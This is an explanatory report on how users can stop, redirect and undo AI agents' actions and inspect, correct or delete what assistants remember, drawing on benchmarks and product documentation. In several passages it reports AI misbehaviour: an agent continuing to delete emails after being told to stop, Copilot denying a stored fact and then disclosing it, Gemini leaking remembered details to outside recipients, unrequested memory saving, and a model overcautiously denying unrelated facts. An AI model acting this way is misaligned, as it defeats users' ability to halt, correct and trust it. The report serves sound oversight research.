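*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) distinguishes a hard interrupt, which forces a model to end its reasoning, from a soft one, such as "Please answer faster", which the model need not follow. The paper concerns a single answer, but the distinction also applies to a whole assistant. If the host program ends the loop and runs no more tool calls, the assistant stops regardless of what the model would have produced next, whereas adding "stop" to the next prompt is only a request that the model may not follow.

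Yue's messages evidently had only the first effect. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) widened the list of phrases that abort a run, giving "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her orders, but a phrase aborts a run only if it is the entire message. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so by default the host program would pass it to the model as guidance the next time the model runs. Users can change a setting so that any new message aborts the run.

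Programs that the assistant has started in the background have to be stopped separately. OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to end them, which again relies on the agent to comply. A user away from the computer may do better to withdraw the assistant's access in the mail service's settings.

Stopping an assistant partway through a task can also leave the user worse off. If the traveller stops it after call 6, the flight leaves on Wednesday but the hotel is still booked for Tuesday, which is worse than either the old trip or the new one. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 agent systems and raised the design problem of whether to abort at once or finish the current step, and what should happen next. At the least, the interface should list which calls ran and which didn't.

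Some products also let the user take over. In ChatGPT's agent mode, a user can take control of the browser, complete a step and hand control back. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent then tries to continue from where it stopped, but sometimes has to set up the run again.

### Redirecting in the middle of a task

Redirecting an assistant instead of stopping it avoids leaving the task half-finished, provided the assistant takes in the new information. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding places on a map. About 60% of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, meeting the updated request in about 55% of tasks, and Mistral Large 3 did worst, at about 23%. Most of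 the successes came within ten further actions.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Some of the tasks may also have been too hard for them even without an interruption. A more important limit is that the new information never invalidated work already done, whereas a traveller who writes "keep the dinner" after call 10 needs the assistant to recognise that it has already made a mistake and reverse it.

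### Checkpoints

File changes can be simple to reverse with checkpoints, which are saved copies of an earlier state. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* describes how they work in Claude Code. The host program backs up each file before the model's editing tools change it, and each user prompt creates a checkpoint. The user can rewind the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last checkpoint.

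The checkpoint covers only changes made through those editing tools. It generally doesn't cover files the model changes with a shell command, or edits by most helper agents.

The host program can't restore the airline's data, because that would mean writing the old data back, and it can't write to the airline's database. It can only request another change, on the airline's terms. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and changes to the outside world, which it can reverse only in part. If the traveller rewound the conversation to before call 10, the dinner would stay cancelled, and the assistant would no longer have any record of cancelling it.

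That mismatch can cause new harm. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes the transfer and then crashes, and the host program restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The model now has no record of the payment, so it sends the transfer again. Because the new request has a new reference number, the bank accepts it as a second payment.

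*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that changing when the host program saves its progress doesn't solve this. A crash between paying and saving leads to a second payment if the program pays first, and can lead to no payment at all if it saves first. The remedy has to involve the bank, for example by having it recognise a repeated request.

### When somebody else has changed the data since

Restoring an old copy is also dangerous when other people use the same data. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's work. Restoring the whole file from the saved copy erased the other person's edit every time. A cautious method, which restores a file only if nobody has touched it since, left the file unchanged, with both edits in place. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's part, worked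 when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

They also found that undoing an agent's work in other tools could remove changes other people had made later. After an agent saved a change to a software project and a colleague then saved another, the standard command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's and kept the agent's. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had later added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared it with the original state would have reported that the undo had succeeded.

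The tests used small invented files, with edits made one after another, so they show that these failures happen but not how often. In the trip example, a colleague might have accepted the new meeting time and booked something else in the old slot. Moving the meeting back would then create a clash, so the assistant should check the calendar first.

### Compensating actions across services

Database researchers developed the saga to handle sequences of steps that no single system can reverse. *POLAR* (2026) traces it to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Each step has a matching compensating action. If something goes wrong after step n, the system runs the compensating actions from n back to 1, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. SagaLLM, a recent adaptation for AI agents, has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the work.

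For the trip, the system would correct the message, rebook the dinner, move the meetings back, change the hotel, and finally change the flight. This order leaves the step most likely to be irreversible, the flight, until last. If Tuesday's flight has sold out, the user has a hotel room from Tuesday but no flight that day. It would be better for the system to check first whether each step can be reversed.

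The traveller wants only the dinner back, not the old trip. To restore the dinner, the assistant needs to compensate for call 10 alone, which requires a log that records each call separately and a decision about which other calls to leave in place.

Planarian, a system described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), combines the two approaches. It takes a snapshot of local data and records a compensating action for each change to an outside service. It can reverse an outside change only if such an action exists and succeeds. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

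A compensating action is itself a tool call, so it can fail too. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used simulated business services, including payments and messaging, to test one common fault, in which a service makes a change but its confirmation is lost. Without faults, two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of the tasks. When the confirmation was lost and the host program simply repeated the call, the models recovered in 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete, and 58% of all trials ended with a duplicate, such as a second charge.

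The result depends heavily on timing. After the main study, Sah and colleagues added a method that first checks whether the change went through. They compared it with repeating the call on four of the tasks.

| When the fault occurred | Recovered by repeating the call | Recovered by checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the service changed anything | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through a change with several parts | 0% | 26% |
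| After the change, before the confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

The best remedy was again a change to the services. When every simulated service could detect and ignore repeated requests, recovery from lost confirmations rose to 97%. Despite the benchmark's name, Sah and colleagues did not test compensating actions, so the study doesn't show how often an assistant would manage to restore a trip.

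### Holding an action back

Because so few actions can be undone, it often makes more sense to delay when they take effect. In the simplest case, the assistant leaves a message to a colleague as a draft, which the user can change or delete before anyone else sees it. Delayed sending works similarly but takes less effort from the user. The mail program holds the message for a set time before sending it, and "undo" cancels the sending during that time.

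A host program could extend this to other calls. For example, it could hold the message and the dinner cancellation until the end of the run and list both in the closing message. Cancelling a dinner an hour later usually costs nothing, but the fare may rise if a flight booking is delayed.

Current products mostly ask for approval before acting rather than undoing actions afterward. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review, partly because some actions are difficult to undo. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says that Cowork asks by default before it permanently deletes files. That protection doesn't apply when Claude operates the computer through the screen, so Claude could delete files that way without asking.

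Support for undoing an agent's actions is less consistent. Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* describes runs as "reviewable and reversible", but the version history for agents restores their settings and can't undo an email an agent has sent. Taskade, which makes project-management software, told users on its forum that documents had a version history but that agents' actions had no one-click undo. None of these products offers a way to reverse a task across several companies' services.

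Asking only about actions that are hard to undo may not reduce the number of prompts users see. Waghmare and Sufi applied rules of this kind, which also covered some outgoing requests after the agent had read data, to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. The rules would have interrupted the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a cruder rule that asked before every change.

Holding actions back could take less of the user's attention, since the user can review several at once at the end of a run. But this works only if the hold lasts until the user looks. A mail program that waits 30 seconds before sending does little to protect someone who has left the assistant running and gone to lunch.

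## What the assistant remembers and how much of it the user can see

The user could delete the note about their back, but first they would have to know that it exists.

Suppose the email to the hotel read, "My back has been bad this week, could I have a firm mattress?", and the assistant saved "The user has a bad back." Three months later, the user asks the assistant to email the office manager about a desk for the company's new building. The assistant requests an adjustable one "because of my back problem". It has now told the user's employer something meant for a hotel, and described one bad week as a lasting condition.

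### How a remark gets into a later request

Between the hotel's email and the office manager's, the remark goes through four steps:

1. Software writes it to memory. In the version of ChatGPT that Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the model did this with an ordinary tool call, to a tool named "bio". In other designs, a background process reads past conversations and extracts what seems useful.
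2. Software merges the new item with older ones. It may drop a duplicate, replace an outdated fact or combine several items, so that the bad back and a request for an aisle seat become "needs comfortable seating".
3. When a new request arrives, software retrieves stored items that look relevant.
4. The host program inserts them into the prompt. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, current assistants typically put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message.

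Products combine several kinds of memory, which differ in what a user could inspect.

| Kind of memory | What the software keeps | What a user could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | Separate sentences, such as "The user has a bad back" | The full list, with the origin of each entry |
| Rewritten summary | A text that the software regenerates as conversations accumulate | The current text, and earlier versions if the company keeps them |
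| Search over past conversations | The conversations themselves | Each search and the passages it returned |
| Connected accounts | Mail, files and photos that were already there | Which items the assistant opened for a given request |

A list of entries can be complete, but a summary is harder to check because one sentence may draw on dozens of conversations and may disappear in the next rewrite. With the last two kinds, there may be no stored fact to display. The assistant could search the user's mail on the day of the desk request and find the hotel email, even if it had never saved anything about the user's back. The subject can therefore come up even when the memory page is empty, and the only useful record is one made when the assistant looks something up.

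### What a record of one memory would contain

A user who wants to know why the email about the desk mentions their back needs to find out what the assistant stored, where that information came from, whether they stated it or the system inferred it, when the assistant has used it, and who else has received it.

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that software should record most of this from the moment it writes a memory. They would attach the source, the time, the author, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced the text, a level of confidence and a history of changes. Each retrieval would add a link to whatever the memory then affected. For the user's back, an invented record along these lines might look like this:

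| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Text | "The user has a bad back" |
| Source | The user's email to the hotel, read in call 2 of the trip |
| Original words | "My back has been bad this week" |
| Author | The assistant, in call 12, without a request from the user |
| How it was derived | Inferred from a temporary complaint |
| Confirmed by the user | Never |
| Used | Once, three months later, in an email to the office manager |

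The third and fifth rows would let the user find the mistake in seconds. Existing memory systems rarely keep this much. Every system in the survey at least partly supported tracking writes and retrievals, but none fully supported handling conflicting memories or checking a memory against evidence. The better-performing security tools monitor memory from outside and can recover how the current run used an item, but not the item's history.

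It is especially important to record whether the user said something or the system inferred it, because the difference can disappear over time. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated users with 24 personal attributes talking to a support agent over several sessions. When the agent had memory, it often replied as if earlier values were correct, including its own guesses. The simulated users confirmed these guesses or left them uncorrected, and the guesses became recorded values. For example, an assistant might write, "I chose an aisle seat because of your back," and a user who just likes aisle seats might answer "Thanks", which looks like confirmation of a back problem.

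Real users may correct more or less often than simulated ones. Still, telling the agent not to state or presuppose personal attributes reduced what the record revealed to about the level without memory, and kept most of the improvement in the agent's replies. Another remedy is to restrict what counts as evidence. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion and assistant systems, describes a system called GAIA that accepts the user's statements as evidence but not the assistant's claims.

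### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Dash and colleagues examined records that 80 regular ChatGPT users had obtained under European data protection law and donated. Sixty-five of the users had memory entries, 2,050 in total.

ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without a detected request. The researchers searched the users' messages for wording such as "remember", "save" or "note that", and found it in only 84 cases. A keyword search can miss requests phrased in other ways, but probably not enough to change the overall result. OpenAI later wrote that these saved memories "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something, but such instructions were uncommon in the donated records.

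The researchers classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data as European law defines it, and 7% as containing data from specially protected categories, most often health. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save it unless the user asked. These percentages are rough because a model did the classifying, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on these categories.

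The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, though much of it was less intrusive than the term suggests. Of those entries, 73% recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, while 14% recorded emotions. Some were very personal, such as one that recorded that the user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family".

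The most reassuring result is that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, but this figure measures how many of the words in a memory also appear in the user's history. That history includes earlier memories, so a mistaken entry can make the next one look grounded. When memories were compared only with the message that triggered them, the overlap was 47%. The measure also ignores omissions. If a user mentioned having a bad back this week, the memory "The user has a bad back" would score well even though it leaves out "this week".

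In a second, more informative test, a model given the same history classified 77% of the entries as stated by the user, directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some low ratings were unfair because the user had uploaded a file that the model couldn't access, but others were for entries that went beyond what the user had said. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is probably right and does no harm if it's wrong, but a similar guess about somebody's health could matter more.

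### How much the visible list leaves out

These records came from a legal request for data, but most users will only look at the memory page in the product's settings. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how much such pages reveal in five products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika.

They invented two users, each with 83 personal attributes, and chose unusual values that a product was unlikely to guess. The users mentioned these attributes in ordinary conversations without asking the product to remember anything. To isolate persistent memory, they deleted the conversations, then looked for the attributes by reading the visible memory list, asking "What do you remember about me?", and asking about each attribute separately. Including later tests, the audit came to about 3,800 sessions. The counts below come from the published percentages.

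| Attributes found, out of 83 | Visible list | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

According to the study's abstract, visible memory reveals around 20% less than the products store. That figure is the average gap of 21.2 percentage points between the visible lists and the answers to specific questions. The gap was larger when the lists were compared with everything the audit found. They displayed an average of 17 out of about 41 attributes, or roughly two in five. Even Claude, whose gap on the published measure was zero, had five stored attributes missing from its list.

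Copilot's memory list was empty after ordinary conversations, but Copilot could still produce 33 attributes. When the invented users pasted in text that happened to contain words such as "remember", about 40% of the attributes appeared on the list. Gemini displayed none of the attributes in either case, although Google's help pages now include an article on viewing a memory summary.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* suggests that users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers. In the audit, that question revealed less than the list did for both ChatGPT and Claude. Asking directly about one fact works better, but a denial is weak evidence that the fact isn't stored. Copilot denied having a birth date in memory, then disclosed it when the request was worded differently.

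In this audit, "stored" means an attribute was on the list or the product could state it. Jarin and colleagues also found that deletion was unreliable, so some answers may have come from leftover conversations instead of a hidden memory. Either way, the assistant could use a fact the user couldn't see. The audit covered only two invented users on free accounts in June and July 2026. OpenAI was introducing a new memory design around that time, and Anthropic did so soon afterwards, so the counts may not describe the current products.

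### A summary or a list

The two companies moved in opposite directions. ChatGPT's saved memories, introduced in 2024, were separate entries written during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many conversations and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT remembers. This can keep memories accurate as the user's circumstances change. After a trip, the process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", while a fixed entry becomes wrong. It might also record that the user's back has got better.

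The user can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI states that the summary doesn't include everything. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. If the summary doesn't mention a user's back, ChatGPT may still remember something about it.

Some users objected to losing the separate entries. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, the user Deltarune complained that the summary gives less control and precision than the list. Another user compared saved memories to a database and the summary to its dashboard, and said that detailed notes on medication, supplements and follow-up dates might shrink to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication". Someone signing as Mark G. replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. OpenAI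 lets some users switch back to the list, which it calls the legacy experience, but those without that option have only the summary.

The people in this thread rely heavily on memory, and several use it to store working instructions, so their posts don't show how many users mind the change. Their objection is still sound, because a summary can contain the same errors as an entry, which a user can point to and fix, but can also be wrong because it leaves out the detail that made the original true.

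Claude's memory used to be a summary that the system updated every 24 hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reported that in late August 2026 Anthropic combined the memory of its chatbot and its office agent. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the new version as a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can read, edit or delete. Anthropic says the list contains everything Claude remembers, but the FORGETMENOT data are too old to test this claim.

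By default, Claude doesn't save health information, so it should never save the remark about the user's back. If the user has turned on sensitive topics, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. That is a good moment to ask, because the user still knows what the hotel email was about. Some people will miss the notice. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), an interview study of disabled users, said, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory".

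Claude can also look up information that isn't in the topic list. On paid plans, it can search past conversations. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that these searches appear as tool calls, with links to the old conversations Claude refers to, so the user can see the source when Claude uses it. The guide doesn't describe similar links from the topic files to the conversations they came from.

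### Sources shown beside the answer

ChatGPT has a similar display for more kinds of memory. When a response draws on personal context, a Sources list may appear below it, with items such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email. If the list under the desk email draft linked to the hotel email, the user could see where the "back problem" came from and remove the sentence before sending.

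OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. Some incompleteness is hard to avoid. The host program could list everything it inserted into the prompt, but much of it might be irrelevant. A shorter list of what mattered requires a judgement about which items influenced the response, and the host program can't observe that influence.

Google makes a weaker promise for Gemini, which can draw on a user's mail, photos and search history. Google says Gemini "will try to" reference or explain what it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google also warns of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics. If Gemini doesn't name its source, users have to suspect such a connection before they can ask about it.

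### Who else receives it

All these displays are for the user, but if the assistant sends the email without waiting for the user to check them, the office manager will already have read it. Models are not good at judging which remembered facts suit which recipient. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark that varies the recipient and the task. Some leading models of the time disclosed up to 69% of the tested attributes where they didn't belong.

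Jarin and colleagues tested whether a real product could leak remembered information through its actions. They tested only Gemini, because the other products didn't send emails on their own during the experiments. Gemini disclosed remembered attributes to an outside recipient in 31.9% of the tests, although nobody had mentioned those attributes in the conversation. They designed the requests to find out whether a leak was possible, so the rate doesn't apply to everyday email.

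Remembered details can reach recipients less obvious than the person an email is addressed to, such as a search service. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use these details to write a web search query, for example by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. Similarly, a search for desks could become a search for desks for people with back pain, and the user might never see the query that was sent.

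People want different kinds of control over what an assistant remembers. In the interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one person wanted the assistant to ask before using a memory, and another wanted to mark stored items as outdated or wrong. Six participants in the study of disabled users discussed keeping separate memories for separate parts of life, which would have kept the hotel email away from the office.

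Some users would rather the assistant never saved certain things. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which people wanted an assistant to forget something they had told it, and used them to build FENCE, which lets users choose categories of information to keep out of memory. The assistant can still use that information for the task at hand. For example, it could ask a hotel for a firm mattress without saving the preference. The 15 people who tried FENCE said they understood more clearly what the assistant would remember than they did with an ordinary memory page.

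The best time to ask the user about a fact that stays in memory is just before the assistant shares it with someone new. The approval prompt for the desk email could read, "This mentions your back problem, from your email to the hotel in March. Include it?" The user could answer in a few seconds without ever opening the memory page. But to write that prompt, the host program would need to have recorded that the fact came from the hotel email, and to recognise the remark after the model had reworded it.

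## Correcting and deleting what the assistant remembers

A user who finds the note about their back may want the assistant to stop bringing it up, to record that the trouble lasted only a week, or to delete the remark entirely. "Forget that" could mean any of these, and each has a different effect on what remains stored.

| Operation | What changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the item | Searches of the memory no longer return it | The company still holds it |
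| Stop mentioning it | The assistant avoids it in replies | The text remains wherever it was |
| Correct it | A new version replaces the old one or joins it | The old version survives in another copy, or in conclusions drawn from it |
| Delete one copy | One stored item disappears | The assistant learns the fact again from another copy |
| Remove everything derived from it | All copies go, along with whatever the software wrote because of them | Other people keep the messages they received |

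### One remark in four places

Suppose the assistant that moved the trip was ChatGPT, with the user's mail account connected. The remark could then be in the hotel email, in the conversation where ChatGPT read that email, in a saved entry ("The user has a bad back"), and in the memory summary. The table applies OpenAI's description of what each control does to this example.

| Control | What it removes or changes | What it leaves |
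|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Makes future mentions less likely | The conversation, the email and any other source |
| Delete the saved entry | The entry, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The conversation and the email |
| Delete the conversation | The conversation | The email and, in many cases, the saved entry |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | The conversation and the email |
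| Disconnect the mail account | ChatGPT's future access to the mailbox | The email, and conversations that already used it |

None of these controls removes the remark from all four places. A partial deletion also may not last, because if the user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the conversations that remain. OpenAI therefore tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. In this example, the user never typed the remark into a chat, so they would first have to work out that it came from an email.

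Even a thorough search for copies of an item can miss the effects it had before it was deleted. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tested a small model whose memory was organised so that software could exclude everything stored from one exchange. The model disclosed fewer of the deleted answers with this method than when Ramesh instructed it to forget. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, possibly because the exchange had already influenced the entries around it. Under a strict definition based on this comparison, forgetting is complete only if the memory after deletion matches one rebuilt without the deleted item.

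### What people want forgotten, and how they try

Xu and colleagues collected the 179 cases from 146 people and sorted them into 15 categories. Privacy law already singles out some of these categories, such as health and beliefs. Others rarely appear in lists of sensitive data, including negative remarks about oneself, emotional lows and conflicts with acquaintances. Context also mattered. A person might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

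The 15 participants in the follow-up study did the same task twice, once with the researchers' tool and once with only ordinary memory controls, in an order that varied by person. Each time, they imagined they had just told the assistant something they didn't want it to remember. With the ordinary controls, only three found the memory page. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

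Those who did try to correct or delete what the assistant remembered often couldn't tell whether it had worked. One participant asked the assistant to forget a phone number, got a confirmation, and then asked for the number as a test. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the participant concluded, "I don't believe it." The doubt was reasonable, because another copy of the number was still visible further up the chat.

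### Testing description, erasure and editing

Many people simply ask the assistant to correct or delete a memory, so it matters what happens to the request. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems of the kind developers build into agents. They were a simple baseline that keeps recent text word for word and puts it all in the prompt, three published systems (Mem0, Letta and HippoRAG 2), and the researchers' own prototype, MilaMem.

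To test description, they loaded each system with excerpts from long conversations, some relevant and some not, and had an agent answer 320 questions about what the memory contained. A second model scored the answers on whether they reported the relevant memories in full, gave their source and status, and left out unrelated material.

To test deletion and editing, the researchers used 100 histories in which some facts depend on others. In the last session of each history, the user changes one fact and asks the agent to delete another. The researchers asked the agent the same questions before and after that session, and counted a success only if both answers were right. Without this rule, an agent with no memory would have passed 94 of the 100 deletion questions, because it never knew the facts.

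| System | Description score | Successful erasures | Successful edits | What a deletion request could do in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context baseline | 84.00% | 0% | 0.61% | Nothing |
| Mem0 | 80.66% | 0% | 2.44% | Nothing, because the test's connection to Mem0 left out its delete function |
| Letta | 65.90% | 19% | 3.66% | Edit the core memory, but not the archive or the conversation history |
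| HippoRAG 2 | 81.61% | 0% | 3.66% | Remove a passage only if the request gave its exact text |
| MilaMem | 82.58% | 47% | 3.05% | Hide up to five records from search |

The description scores overstate how well the systems did, because an incomplete answer gets half credit. The agent with no memory scored 35.21%, mainly for correctly reporting that it had nothing and for not revealing unrelated material. Only 34.69% to 58.44% of the answers from the five systems met every requirement. The systems did especially badly at separating current facts from outdated ones, which they did fully in 25% to 46.25% of the relevant cases. A user who asks "What do you know about my health?" could easily be told about a bad back and not learn that a later message had corrected it.

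The edit scores come from a test that was harder than its name suggests. Its questions covered only facts that depended on the one the user had changed, not the changed fact itself. Suppose a user has said that they cycle to their old office and would take the train to the new one, and then mentions that they have moved to the new office. The test question would be how they get to work, and an answer that mentions both the bicycle and the train would fail.

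### Which failures belong to the test

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the zero scores for Mem0 and HippoRAG 2 reflect how they connected those systems. Mem0 can delete a record when a program supplies its identifier, so a product built on it could offer a working delete button. The benchmark also entered corrections as ordinary messages, without a separate command for editing a record, so it didn't measure what happens when a user opens a memory page and rewrites a sentence.

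The procedure may also have made erasure harder. The software stored each question and answer from the first round, so it could add a new copy of a fact shortly before the user asked to delete it. The results come from one run per system, and the researchers didn't check the judging model against human judges. None of the five systems is a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude, although the audit by Jarin and colleagues also found deletion unreliable in such products.

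MilaMem's 47%, the best score on the benchmark, overstates in one respect how well it deletes information. The score is based on answers, so it measures how often MilaMem successfully hides information. MilaMem hides deleted records from search but keeps them in a raw log, and its confirmation covers only the records it hid, not other mentions of the same fact.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another benchmark, which gives a better idea of where requests to forget go wrong. It contains 50 long simulated histories with 135 such requests. The requests cover single facts, combinations, whole subjects, periods of time, replacements, and conclusions the user never stated. The researchers also made a version of each history with small talk in place of the requests, so they could tell whether an assistant had forgotten something or never learned it.

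They tested six memory systems, and also gave two models the whole conversation with no separate memory. No combination of system and model fully passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The standard was strict, since a system had to forget the target, resist five kinds of trick question, keep three unrelated facts and, in most cases, learn a similar new fact. Results were poor even for forgetting alone, with success rates from 7.1% to 53.6%.

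In most of the memory systems, a request to forget something did not change the data already stored. The simplest system saved "please forget my address" as another message and kept the address. Another system compressed each stretch of conversation into notes once and never revised them, so a request could affect only the notes on the stretch in which it appeared.

Some systems instead deleted or withheld too much. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the entire conversation in its prompt, couldn't delete anything, but it became so cautious that it denied knowing unrelated facts. In a real product, such an assistant would look as though it had obeyed the request to delete.

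Replacements went much better. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. This is consistent with the very low edit scores in HEAMS, because Xie and colleagues asked for the changed fact itself, while Goel and colleagues asked about its consequences. Together, the results suggest that an assistant will often learn a user's new address but still plan the journey from the old one. The old value also usually remained in memory, and a trick question could make the system reveal it.

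### Keeping a fact out of memory

If removal is this unreliable, it may be better never to store the fact. Goel and colleagues tested retention rules such as "Do not retain the user's health information." A language model reads each new item and decides whether the rule allows storing it.

The researchers combined 96 one-sentence facts in 12 categories with 12 rules, each forbidding one category, so every fact was forbidden under one rule and allowed under the other 11. Without enforcement, MilaMem could recall up to 100% of the forbidden facts. With enforcement, that upper limit fell to 15.63%, or 15 of 96. Both figures are upper limits because the researchers counted a forbidden fact as a failure if it got into memory, whether or not a later search returned it.

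Recall of permitted facts fell from 100% to 84.47%. The rule-checker blocked 245 items, 164 of which the user had allowed. Most of these errors involved facts that look sensitive. The rule-checker dropped half of the health facts under rules about other subjects, and 62 of 88 facts about government identity documents. It seems to have blocked sentences partly because they looked private, instead of applying only the user's rule. If a traveller's only rule was about finances, the assistant might also fail to remember an allergy.

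The checker also accepts or rejects each item as a whole. If one message contains both the hotel dates and the remark about the user's back, a rule against health information blocks the dates too. FENCE, the tool by Xu and colleagues, has the same problem with entire conversations, which it keeps out of memory when any part falls into a protected category. One participant pointed out that a long-running chat might contain months of unrelated context.

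Several participants were nevertheless willing to accept some overprotection, because they could restore a useful fact but couldn't be sure of removing an unwanted one. The test results support that reasoning. It depends on the user noticing that a fact is missing, and FENCE helps by displaying a banner that names the category it detected.

### Penalising the use of old memories

A memory can also become wrong without anybody asking the assistant to forget it. Most memory tests check whether an answer contains the right facts and ignore any outdated ones beside them. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that subtracts for these:

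FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required current facts that appear in the answer. FAA is the share of outdated or deleted facts that the answer leaves out. The weight λ is the number of facts to leave out divided by the total number of facts checked.

Suppose a user asks for advice on an office chair. A good answer should reflect three current preferences and ignore the back complaint, which has passed. An answer that reflects all three preferences but also recommends lumbar support "for your back problem" has an MPA of 1 and an FAA of 0. With λ at 1/4, it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, whereas it would get full marks on an ordinary test. The penalty depends on how many facts are outdated, not on how much harm they do, so revealing a health problem lowers the score no more than recommending the wrong film.

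Uddin and colleagues simulated ten users over periods from a week to three months and tested six memory systems. They added each system's scores on three types of task, for a maximum of 300 points. The penalty for outdated facts lowered the totals by an average of about 18 points after a week and 29 after three months.

They also read 25 faulty recommendations from the best-performing system and traced 16 to outdated memories. In one, the assistant suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. All six systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, to write their answers, but a newer model would have the same problem if the memory included the old preference and not the change.

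### Rights under European data protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including data they may not be able to view or change through a company's settings. Article 15 lets them obtain a copy of the data. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, so a user could ask for "The user has a bad back" to become "The user's back hurt for a week in March". Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. Exceptions include data the company needs for legal claims.

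It is less certain how far these rights extend to an assistant's inferences. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, which could easily include an assistant's guess. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use the right of correction to change wrong answers.

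If an assistant stores a guess about a user's health, the user could probably obtain that entry and dispute it. A summary is harder to dispute, because each sentence may be accurate while the whole misleads by omission. A conclusion that the model never stores, but draws again from old emails each time, is the hardest to correct, because the company could change only the emails, and those may be accurate.

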